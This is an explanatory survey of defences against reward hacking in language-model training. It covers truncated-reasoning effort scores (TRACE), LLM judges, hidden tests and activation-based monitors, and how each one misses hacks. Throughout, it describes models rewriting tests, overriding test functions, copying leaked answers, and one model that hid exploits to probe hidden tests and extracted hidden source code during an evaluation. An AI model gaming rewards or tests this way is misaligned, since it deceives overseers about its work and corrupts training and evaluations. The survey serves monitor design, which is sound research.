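# Defences against reward hacking compared: reasoning-effort measurement, inoculation prompting and output classifiers

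## What reward hacking is and where a defence can act

Reward hacking means earning a high training reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. It matters for language models because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is usually a short program or another language model. It is imperfect, and over thousands of attempts a model has many chances to find the grader's flaws.

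Some defences against reward hacking measure how much of its reasoning the model needed to earn the reward. Others use classifiers to detect hacks in the model's outputs, reasoning or internal activations. Inoculation prompting instead instructs the model to hack during training, so that it does not learn to hack without being asked.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking using two quantities. The proxy reward is the score used in training. The true reward is the judgement that this score stands in for, and it is often unavailable. A model hacks when it exploits a loophole to raise the proxy reward but does badly on the true reward.

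*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding example in which both the proxy reward and the true reward can be measured exactly. It uses an arithmetic game in which the player must combine a few numbers, each used once, into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and another with the test that checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test returns "True". The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. But the model may edit both files, so it can rewrite the test to always return "True", or change the target to a number it can reach. A response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack. In training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, rewrote the test in almost all of its hacks, while the even smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct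 changed the target in all of its hacks.

In the mathematics example, Wang and colleagues put the correct answer at the start of each problem, where it looks like a problem number. The grader checks only the final answer, so a model gets the same reward for copying the answer as for solving the problem. In one problem, a horse earns and spends carrots as it jumps around a chessboard. The trained model calculated a net gain of 2 carrots, considered whether such a path was possible, and then gave the "problem number", 0, as the maximum.

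### Where the loophole lies, and whether the model mentions it

The carrot problem has an in-context loophole, meaning that the prompt or environment leaks an answer or gives the model a tool for changing the evaluation. A reward-model loophole is a flaw in the scorer. Wang and colleagues also built one of these, using a grader that accepted the correct answer or any negative number. In one response, the model reached 22 in its reasoning and then answered −22. For programming tasks, their grader passed any code containing the keyword "else".

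The types sometimes overlap. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) told the model the name of the function that would test its code. If the model defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the real test. The prompt reveals the name, but a more robust scorer would have made knowing it useless. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) add another type, guessing on multiple-choice questions. This could also be counted as a scorer flaw, since a grader that checks only the chosen letter cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a deduction.

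Reward hacks also differ in whether the model mentions the exploit in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. A reader can find the exploit there in an explicit hack, but not in an implicit one. The carrot response is implicit because it reads like a student who had second thoughts.

Which of the two a model produces depends partly on how much work the shortcut takes. Wang and colleagues varied this by disguising the leaked answer as a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. The model needed more training steps to start exploiting the harder hints, though it reached nearly full reward in every version. A large language model that read the reasoning caught hacks that required a calculation but missed those that used the plain hint. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to write a calculation down to do it, but can copy a number without mentioning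 it. If that is right, the easiest loopholes to exploit also leave the least evidence in the reasoning.

### One training step and three points of intervention

Wong and colleagues describe a typical training set-up. At each step the procedure draws 16 programming problems, and the model (Qwen3-4B) writes 16 complete responses, or rollouts, to each, 256 in all. The scorer gives 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes every test. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares each rollout with the other fifteen for the same problem:

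advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A separate term discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Training repeats this for 400 steps.

Suppose that fifteen rollouts on a hard problem compile but fail, earning 0.5 each, and the sixteenth replaces the test function and earns 3.5. The group mean is about 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.73, so the hack has an advantage of +3.87 and each failure has −0.26. A correct solution would have had the same +3.87, because the update doesn't depend on how a rollout got its reward. If all sixteen had earned 0.5, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem, which is why a single hack on a hard problem can have such a large effect on training.

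Supervised fine-tuning has no such competition. The developer collects finished responses, often from a stronger model, and trains the model to reproduce them word by word. Hacks enter training only if the collected responses contain them, but they are hard to keep out. Khalifa and colleagues gathered about 16,000 solutions to their number game from OpenAI's o4-mini and followed common practice by keeping only those that passed the test. This filter can't remove successful hacks, which pass the test by definition. Of the 15,599 remaining solutions, about 1.2% were hacks, fewer than 200.

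When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on the contaminated solutions before reinforcement learning, and several of these started hacking within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most probable next word. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, and the reason is not clear.

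A defence can enter this process at three points.

Monitors work on the response and its reasoning. A monitor is any procedure that labels a response as a hack or not. It may truncate the reasoning and measure how early the model can obtain the reward, have a second language model judge the text, or run a small classifier on the model's internal activations. On its own, a monitor does not change what the model learns.

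A developer can use the monitor's labels at the reward stage, either by subtracting points from flagged rollouts (a penalty) or by dropping those rollouts from the update (screening).

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt. The developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the undesired behaviour, then removes that instruction after training. Unlike a monitor, the method doesn't flag responses, so a developer who relies on it alone never finds out which rollouts were hacks. Its success is measured by how the model later behaves without the instruction, rather than by the share of hacks caught.

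### How researchers obtain true labels

Evaluating a monitor requires knowing which responses were hacks, and the proxy reward does not distinguish them from legitimate solutions. Researchers usually use a counterfactual test, in which they remove or falsify the loophole and check whether the response still earns its reward.

To test whether a model relied on a leaked answer, Wang and colleagues replace the correct hint with a wrong one and run the model again. If the model is right with the correct hint and fails with the wrong one, they label the original response a hack. If it is right both times, they count the response as honest. They regard this as stricter than deleting the hint. To test whether a response exploited a flawed scorer, they don't need a second run, because they can put the same response through a scorer without the flaw. The hint test can label an honest response as a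 hack, because a model that solves a problem only some of the time may succeed honestly on the first run and fail on the second.

In coding environments, researchers can run the real tests alongside the broken ones. *SimHack* (2026) describes environments that give full reward for passing either the real tests or a weaker check, and sorts each response into "hack", "correct" or "other". Wong and colleagues use five labels, because a model may try to replace the test function and still fail, or replace it when its solution was already correct.

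*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification, for instance by changing one expected value from 2 to 3, and instructed models to give the specification priority. No honest solution can pass these tests, so every pass is a hack. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks derived from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, when a single expected value was changed, but only 2.9% of those derived from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. The method yields unambiguous examples of hacks but no honest passes, so measuring how often a monitor wrongly flags honest responses requires examples from elsewhere.

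Whether failed attempts count as reward hacking matters when training a monitor. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, labelled 173,561 coding sessions for whether the model attempted a shortcut and whether the shortcut also passed the visible tests. They scored monitors by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a monitor ranks a random hack above a random honest response to the same problem; 0.5 is chance. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at recognizing attempts, while monitors trained on attempts scored between 0.962 and 0.998. The worst monitors in the first group usually ranked attempted hacks below honest responses. A developer who trains a monitor only on successful exploits is therefore partly training it to treat failed attempts as acceptable.

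All these tests require someone to know the loophole in advance, and in ordinary training nobody has a list of loopholes, so researchers rely on judgement instead. Wang, Pham and colleagues had GPT-5 decide whether the reasoning behind multiple-choice answers was sound. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, language-model judges and a check for edited test files, with human review as a reference. The judge did very well on unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. That is encouraging for clear cases, but independent labels are needed most for ambiguous ones, and a judge's verdict is poor evidence for evaluating another judge.

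### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Given true labels, four counts describe a monitor's performance. Here is an invented case with 1,000 responses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest responses | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of hacks that the monitor flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that it flags by mistake, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.71 here. Accuracy is the share of all responses that the monitor labels correctly, 93.5%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 90%.

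If hacks are rarer, at 20 in 1,000 responses, the same monitor catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 honest responses. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but precision falls to 25% and F1 to 0.38. F1 scores from experiments with different shares of hacks are therefore not comparable.

Most monitors produce a score and flag responses that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false positives. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the same instructions for spotting hacks and the same threshold. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest responses, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%. Wong and colleagues instead set the threshold for their activation classifier so that it would wrongly flag 5% of honest responses in a validation set. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about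 13 responses in a training step with 256 honest rollouts.

### A current case: GPT-5.6 Sol

The same problem with labels affects the evaluation of finished models. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that would take a human from minutes to a full day.

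METR counted an attempt as cheating if it improved the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

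METR normally treats cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate from the same answers more than twentyfold, to over 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust.

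The case does not establish that flawed training rewards taught GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation was not fully independent because OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved and by OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved far less, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

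## Measuring reasoning effort by cutting the reasoning short

METR could see how GPT-5.6 Sol cheated because the model did so openly. An implicit hack leaves no trace in the reasoning, so Wang and colleagues looked for a sign of hacking that doesn't depend on the model disclosing it. Their method, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, assumes that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than doing the task. A model that copies a leaked answer could therefore earn its reward after writing little or none of its reasoning, while a model that solves the problem can't earn it until its reasoning is close to the answer.

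Reasoning length is a poor guide to this effort, because a model can copy an answer and still write a page of plausible working around it. Wang and colleagues trained one model with a loophole and another without, and tracked reasoning length and how far each model had drifted from its starting point. Both measures changed in much the same way in the two models, and neither showed when the hacking began.

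One of their problems is to count the irregular triangles whose corners are vertices of a cube. The prompt began with the answer, 24, disguised as a problem number. The model counted 56 possible triangles, later arrived at −20, noticed that this was impossible, then "re-evaluated" and got 24. But when the researchers interrupted the reasoning early and made the model answer, it could already give 24.

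### Early answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of interruption, called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer or only accompanies a conclusion it has already reached. Using a model with 175 billion parameters, they collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each sample short after each sentence in turn and checked how often the model gave the same answer as with the complete text.

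They summarized each task by the area over the resulting curve, where a low value means the reasoning made little difference. The area was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 for ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. In another test, they replaced the reasoning with strings of dots up to the same length. Accuracy did not improve on any task, which is further evidence that longer text does not by itself mean more reasoning, at least in that model.

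Wang and colleagues changed the method in two ways. They score individual responses, whereas Lanham and colleagues compared tasks. They also check whether an early answer earns the reward, rather than whether it matches the final answer. If a flawed grader accepts any negative number, for example, a model might answer −3 at one cut and −22 at the next, and both would earn the reward even though they don't match.

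### Computing the TRACE score

Wang and colleagues call their procedure TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. It has six steps.

1. Take a finished response and cut its chain of thought at fixed percentages of its length.
2. After each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Sample from the model. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues draw five answers at each cut with some randomness. In code, they draw one program at each cut with none.
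4. Average the proxy reward at each cut. In mathematics this is the share of the five answers that the grader accepts. In code it is the share of tests that the program passes, or 1 if the program exploits a planted flaw in the scorer.
5. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score, which lies between 0 and 1.
6. Compare the score with the mean TRACE score of the same model before reinforcement learning, and flag the response if its score is higher.

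The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation for two responses to a mathematics problem.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Solved problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 |

The area is the width of each step, 0.2, times the sum of the average rewards across the steps:

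copied answer: 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.92

solved problem: 0.2 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.30

Both responses end with an accepted answer and would earn the same reward in training. If the starting model averaged 0.45, the procedure would flag only the copied answer.

The threshold comes from the starting model because developers normally have no version of the trained model that is known not to hack. Wang and colleagues argue that the starting model's average reflects normal effort on the easiest problems. If the trained model needs less of its reasoning than that on harder problems, they infer that it has found a shortcut. This assumes that the starting model was not already hacking.

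The method needs no labelled examples or second language model, but it needs many extra samples. With six cuts, one mathematics response requires 30 forced answers, so a training step with 256 rollouts would require 7,680. Each answer is short, although the model also has to process the truncated reasoning before it. For code, six cuts mean writing and testing six complete programs per response. Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that reuses activations the model has already computed, so it adds 8 milliseconds and no further runs of the model, though they needed labelled coding sessions to train it.

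Five samples per cut also give a rough estimate. If the true chance of earning the reward were 50% at every cut, the six-cut score would have a standard error of just under 0.1. Responses near the threshold could then land above or below it by luck.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) also uses the name TRACE, for its collection of 517 coding trajectories. That collection is a test set for language-model judges and does not use the TRACE score.

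### Experiments with planted loopholes

Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in environments with and without loopholes. They classified a model as hacking once it earned more reward than a counterpart trained on the same task without the loophole.

The mathematics problems came from Big-Math, with 24,379 for training and 1,498 for validation and detection. The programming problems came from APPS, with 896 for training and 2,297 for detection, which included the training problems. Three of the four loopholes were the disguised answer, the grader that accepts negative numbers and the grader that accepts any program containing "else". For the fourth, the researchers put a complete, correct program in the prompt, told the model not to use it and asked it to say so if it did. They expected this request to help a monitor that reads the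 reasoning, since a model that complied with it would admit using the program.

For comparison, language-model judges assessed the responses using written criteria for spotting hacks. The mathematics judge had 72 billion parameters and the code judge had 32 billion, many more than the models they assessed.

The initial test used hacks from the hacking models and honest responses from their counterparts, all to the same prompts and with full reward. Wang and colleagues report gains over the judges of more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in code. The judge did especially badly on some models that exploited the negative-number loophole. These models solved the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer, so their reasoning contained almost no sign of the hack. But when the researchers cut the reasoning short, the models were already giving negative answers, which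 the flawed grader accepted.

In this test, the hacks and the honest responses came from different models, so a monitor could score well by recognizing the model rather than the hack. The researchers therefore ran further tests in which one model produced both. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on data in which every prompt leaked the answer, then gave it problems with and without the leak.

In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while the judge levelled off around 0.7 and caught hacks mostly by noticing logical errors. In code, TRACE stayed around 0.6 and the judge below 0.1. An F1 of 0.6 is useful but far from reliable. A monitor would score 0.6, for example, if it caught 60% of the hacks and 40% of its flags were wrong.

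Even the single-model test leaves out the case where a model that has learned to copy leaked answers sees a leak but solves the problem properly. Many of the test's honest examples came from prompts with no leaked answer, where an early reward is hard to obtain by any route. With a leak in the prompt, the model might still copy it when forced to answer early, and its honest response would then get a high TRACE score. TRACE measures how early the reward became available to the model, which is good evidence about whether the model needed its reasoning but doesn't settle whether it used that reasoning.

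Training data usually comes from several sources, and perhaps only one of them has a loophole. Wang and colleagues simulated this by putting leaked answers in about 25% of the mathematics data, all of it from the Olympiad portion. In a separate run, they made the grader accept negative numbers for half the data and reworded the instructions for that half. The models learned to hack where they could. TRACE's F1 score quickly rose above 0.8 in both runs, while the judge's stayed lower.

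The result does not seem to depend on the training algorithm. Most of the experiments used RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt. With GRPO, the hacking model's score rose in the same way. The honest model's score fell during training, which made the two easier to separate.

### Finding the loophole

A list of flagged responses doesn't show a developer what is wrong with the training environment. Wang and colleagues tried to identify the flaw from the TRACE scores in the mixed-data setting. They divided the responses into two groups by score alone with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then showed samples from both groups to a language model and asked what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole. It did not find the loophole when they grouped the responses by the judge's verdicts instead.

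The prompt, however, told the language model that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts". The scores did separate the groups, but that sentence gave away what kind of difference to look for and where. A fair test of whether the language model could find the difference unaided would omit it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real loopholes may be subtler and need better tools for comparing groups of texts. They also suggest that a language model could find flaws in a scorer by examining how the graders differ between groups, but they did not try this.

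### Weaker results early in training

Wang, Pham and colleagues reran TRACE in 2026 to compare it with their own monitor, which computes how training on a response would change some of the model's parameters, compresses that change into a short list of numbers and groups similar responses. One researcher worked on both papers, so the rerun isn't fully independent. The F1 scores were approximately as follows.

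| Setting | TRACE | LLM judge | Parameter-change monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice logic | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Code with a leaked solution | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Mathematics with a leaked answer, early in training | 53% at most | 43% at most | 75% at step 10 |

The code result matches the original closely, but the mathematics result is far below 1.0. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues began their mathematics evaluation once the hacking model had overtaken its honest counterpart, whereas Wang, Pham and colleagues concentrated on the period before hacking became dominant, at around step 20. They found that TRACE and the judge became useful only once the hacks were obvious in the text, which is later than a developer would want the warning.

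The comparison favours the parameter-change monitor because a strong language model labelled 16 examples from each of that monitor's groups, and TRACE had no such help. The parameter-change monitor also got worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks, so it is not better at every stage.

The same researchers tested whether TRACE could clean up training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacks became dominant, sampled new responses and kept those with correct final answers. They then used TRACE to choose the responses that looked most honest and fine-tuned the model on them. In mathematics, accuracy without the loophole rose from 30.5% to 35.0%, compared with 32.0% with random selection. A model trained on clean data reached 48.4%. In code, accuracy fell from 19.6% to 15.4%, slightly below the 15.9% from random selection.

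The gains may have been small because many of the responses TRACE selected were not honest. In mathematics, 71% of them were honest by the counterfactual test, compared with 88% of those selected by the parameter-change monitor. Penalising high TRACE scores during reinforcement learning would be riskier, because Wang and colleagues expect the model to learn hacks that earn the reward only with the full reasoning, though they did not test this.

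### Where the premise fails

TRACE only works if a model writes out its reasoning. With the "else" loophole, Qwen2.5-1.5B stopped writing any reasoning before its code, so Wang and colleagues had to leave the model out of their results. TRACE would have the same problem with models that reason in internal vectors instead of words.

The method also needs a task that an honest model can't solve without reasoning. On ARC Easy, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested got 96% of questions right both with and without reasoning. Almost all of its honest answers would earn the reward at the first cut and get a TRACE score close to 1. The starting model's average score, which sets the threshold, would be equally high. This would avoid large numbers of false alarms, but hacks could hardly score above the threshold.

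On a multiple-choice question with five options, a random guess earns the reward one time in five, so a model that doesn't know the answer starts with an average reward of 0.2 rather than 0. Wang and colleagues found that models relied less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions or on Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle. They suspect that the models were guessing from the available answers. If so, a high score does indicate a kind of hack, but the score alone can't distinguish guessing from an honest answer to an easy question. The 60% F1 on multiple-choice logic suggests that the score still provides some information about hacking.

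These limits may become more serious as models improve. Lanham and colleagues found that on most of their tasks, larger and more capable models produced reasoning that had less influence on the answer. When a model can do a task without written reasoning, its honest responses look more like hacks to TRACE. Wang and colleagues present TRACE as a method that scales well because it relies on the monitored model's own answers, so a stronger model doesn't require a stronger judge. That advantage would remain, but it wouldn't make honest responses easier to tell from hacks. The TRACE experiments so far used fairly small models on problems that were hard for them, which is where the method should work best.

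Honest models also overthink, continuing to write after they have found the answer. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the way through its reasoning and spends the rest checking. If its rewards at the six cuts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, its TRACE score is 0.70, well above the 0.30 of the honest response in the earlier example. Overthinking is probably common. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) describes methods that stop a model once its answer stops changing, and reports that they shorten the reasoning without making it much less faithful.

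If reinforcement learning teaches a model to overthink on every problem, all its scores will rise. Wang and colleagues propose measuring this rise by comparing the trained model with the starting model on clean problems, then adjusting the threshold to match. They have not tested the adjustment, and it requires problems that the developer knows have no loopholes.

A starting model that already hacks causes the opposite error, because its hacks raise the threshold. If 80% of its responses scored 0.40 and the other 20% were hacks that scored 0.95, the threshold would be 0.51 instead of 0.40, and hacks that scored between 0.40 and 0.51 would go undetected. This is a realistic worry because Khalifa and colleagues found hacks in their fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues suggest three remedies, which are also untested: setting the threshold on a small set of examples believed to be clean, using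 a percentile instead of the mean, or averaging over several checkpoints.

Some hacks take a lot of effort, which contradicts the premise that hacking takes less effort than solving the task. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) discusses models that answer hard science questions by guessing a result and verifying it instead of deriving it. Since the benchmark checks only the final answer, a successful search looks the same as a derivation. The paper conjectures, but doesn't claim to have shown, that reinforcement learning rewards this habit because guessing and verifying always beats giving up. A model that tries many candidates before one fits would find its answer late and get a low TRACE score.

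For complex loopholes, Wang and colleagues suggest telling the model to wrap up its reasoning instead of forcing an immediate answer. A model that could finish quickly would reveal low effort even if it still had a few steps to write. They haven't tested this either, and it would not help with a hack that takes as much work as the task. A judge may do better on such hacks, as it did when the model had to calculate the leaked answer.

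TRACE is even harder to apply to long agent tasks. A coding agent may edit files and run commands for hours, and its result is the state of those files rather than a line at the end of its reasoning. To apply TRACE halfway through, a researcher would have to restore the files to their state at that point and ask the agent to finish in one step. An honest agent could rarely do this, and perhaps a hacking agent couldn't either. Jiang and colleagues worked with sessions of up to three rounds of writing, testing and revising code, and they describe TRACE but do not include it among the monitors they compare.

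In such tasks, the agent's own text may be more useful. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that two judges both labelled as hacks. In 59% of them, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 43%, it identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. These shares may be lower among all hacks, because the judges could have missed runs in which the agent revealed less.

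### Other measures of effort

Some of these problems come from having to force and grade new answers, and other measures of effort avoid that step. One option is to look at the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. *LIFT* (2025) measures how much the logarithm of this probability drops when the researcher removes a step and everything after it:

drop at step i = log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

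A small drop means that the earlier steps had already made the answer likely. Measuring the drop needs no sampling, so it should take less compute and be less noisy than forcing five answers. However, it would do worse on the negative-number loophole because it tracks one particular answer. A model could be certain to write some negative number long before −22 became likely.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measures the early commitment rate, the share of responses in which the probability of the answer has passed a threshold by the middle of the reasoning. The paper compares this rate with a measure of whether the model commits to its answer internally at the same time as the text reaches it. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.048), so committing early is distinct from writing misleading reasoning. A monitor based only on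 early commitment could not distinguish a model that settles on its answer early and says so at once from one that settles early and pretends to go on working.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses gradients instead of truncation to compare how much the prompt and the reasoning influence the answer. Gradients show how strongly the answer would respond to small changes in the input. If the model reached its answer honestly, the prompt should affect the answer mainly through the reasoning, whereas a copied answer can come straight from the prompt. The paper argues for this approach on the grounds that truncation and planted hints have to be designed separately for each task or shortcut.

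Wang and colleagues single out one measure for future work, from *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It measures how much computation goes into each token, a word or piece of a word. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction of the next token at each layer. Chen and colleagues compare each provisional prediction with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. They count it as a deep-thinking token if it settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers, which are layers 31 to 36 in a 36-layer model.

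deep-thinking ratio = deep-thinking tokens ÷ all tokens in the response

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, with 25 responses to each question. They sorted the responses into five groups by their ratio and measured how closely the ratio tracked accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.69 and was negative in only 2 of the 32 combinations of model variant and question set. The correlation between response length and accuracy averaged −0.59, so longer responses tended to be less accurate. Chen and colleagues also sampled 48 responses to each question, calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each response, and took a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios. This matched or beat a vote among all 48 and used about half the computation.

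None of these experiments involved reward hacking. A correlation across five groups also shows little about whether the ratio could classify a single response. Hacks should reverse the pattern, because a copied answer takes little effort and is still correct. However, in an example from Chen and colleagues, the answer "13" settled in earlier layers after the model had written it once. If an answer leaked in the prompt has the same effect, copied answers would settle early, and a monitor could detect them without forcing the model to answer.

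## Classifiers that read the output, the reasoning or the activations

Measuring effort reveals a hack only if the hack was easier than the task. A classifier looks for the hack itself, so it can also catch one that took a lot of work, as long as the evidence is in the material it reads.

### Hidden tests

The simplest detector for code is a second set of tests that the model never sees. If a program passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, the developer suspects a hack. This works well against hard-coding, where the model writes a program that recognizes the inputs in the visible tests and prints the expected outputs, because such a program can't produce correct outputs for new inputs.

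Jiang and colleagues ran 12 hidden test cases for each of their programming problems, and the results depended heavily on the loophole. In sessions where the model could not change the visible tests, 79% of shortcut attempts (4,304 of 5,466) passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. In sessions where it could edit the visible tests, the share was 13% (333 of 2,478).

Hidden tests miss the other attempts because they check whether a program is correct, not whether the model took a shortcut. A model may delete one failing test and then fail another, which looks like an ordinary failure. It may also take a shortcut and still pass the hidden tests, as happened in 150 of the sessions with read-only tests.

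Hidden tests can also make an ordinary bug look like reward hacking. A program that mishandles a rare case can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, just as a hard-coded program does, and someone has to read the code to tell them apart. Gabor and colleagues saw OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code hack openly in their experiments, and found that hidden tests added little to a language-model judge. The difficulty of telling bugs from hacks may be part of the reason.

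Many tasks have no equivalent of a hidden test. A hard science question, for example, has only a final answer to check, and the reward already depends on that. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* therefore examines the working, using a judge with about 1,900 words of instructions.

### A language-model judge of the output

An LLM judge can score any text. The developer gives it the task, the response and a description of reward hacking. Wong and colleagues used Qwen3 235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as the model it monitored. Its instructions described the programming environment and reward hacking in general, but not the loophole, and it returned a score from 0 to 10. The monitored model wrote no chain of thought in these experiments, so the judge could assess only the output.

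Quan and colleagues ran a much broader test. They gathered hacks and honest responses from eleven public datasets and gave judges 5,021 responses from six of them. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUC of 0.962, and the worst, GPT-5 Nano, reached 0.817. (AUC here compares hacks and honest responses across all the datasets, so a judge can gain from telling easy hacks in one dataset from easy honest responses in another. When each dataset counts separately and equally, Qwen's average is 0.943.)

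The four strongest judges that assessed all six datasets had an accuracy of about 98–100% on reward tampering, meaning edits to the code that computes the reward. These examples came from the number game of Khalifa and colleagues, where the edit is easy to see in the rewritten test file. The judges did worst on environment exploitation, such as changing a timeout so that a failing check passes, with an accuracy between 54% and 72% on at most 43 examples.

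The same four judges also did worse on the two datasets that contain long sessions with tools. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other datasets, and their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets differ in other ways too, including the kinds of hack and how people checked the labels, so length alone may not explain the drop.

One way to deal with a long transcript is to have a model quote the suspicious passages and let the judge read only those. When Qwen 3.5 Flash did both jobs, its AUC on a smaller set of 800 responses was 0.958, compared with 0.977 when it read the whole transcript. When GPT-5 Nano, a weaker model, chose the passages instead, Qwen's AUC fell to 0.879, because Qwen couldn't use evidence that Nano had left out.

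Transcripts sometimes lack the evidence needed to detect a hack. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, the agent's transcript and the recorded outcome for a small sample of runs from 26 tasks. The model correctly judged whether a run was a hack 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts, it did worse than chance, missing 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

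With so few runs, the exact figures mean little, and the choice of runs probably explains part of the gap between this result and Quan and colleagues' much better ones. But there is good reason to expect some gap, because whether changing a file counts as a hack can depend on whether the grader uses that file. The judge in *BenchShield* could not see the grader's source code or the records of what happened on the host machine, whereas in the number game the checking code was in the transcript.

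### Judging trajectories side by side

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (January 2026) tests judges on hacks that are meant to be hard to spot. It has 517 coding trajectories, of which 268 contain hacks and 249 are benign. The trajectories average 26 messages, and the hacks cover 54 categories. In one category, the agent sets a model's predictions equal to the correct labels of the test data. In another, a user wants a faster program and the agent raises the time limit.

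Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, with instructions to let each hack emerge gradually and to make the benign trajectories hard to recognize as benign. Three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81%. Performance on this collection therefore measures how well judges handle difficult, artificial cases, and may understate how many ordinary hacks they would catch.

The judges assessed trajectories one at a time and in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single trajectories and 63% when it could compare them. The paper calls this score the detection rate and in one place describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but it formally defines the score as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing hacks and for recognizing benign trajectories.

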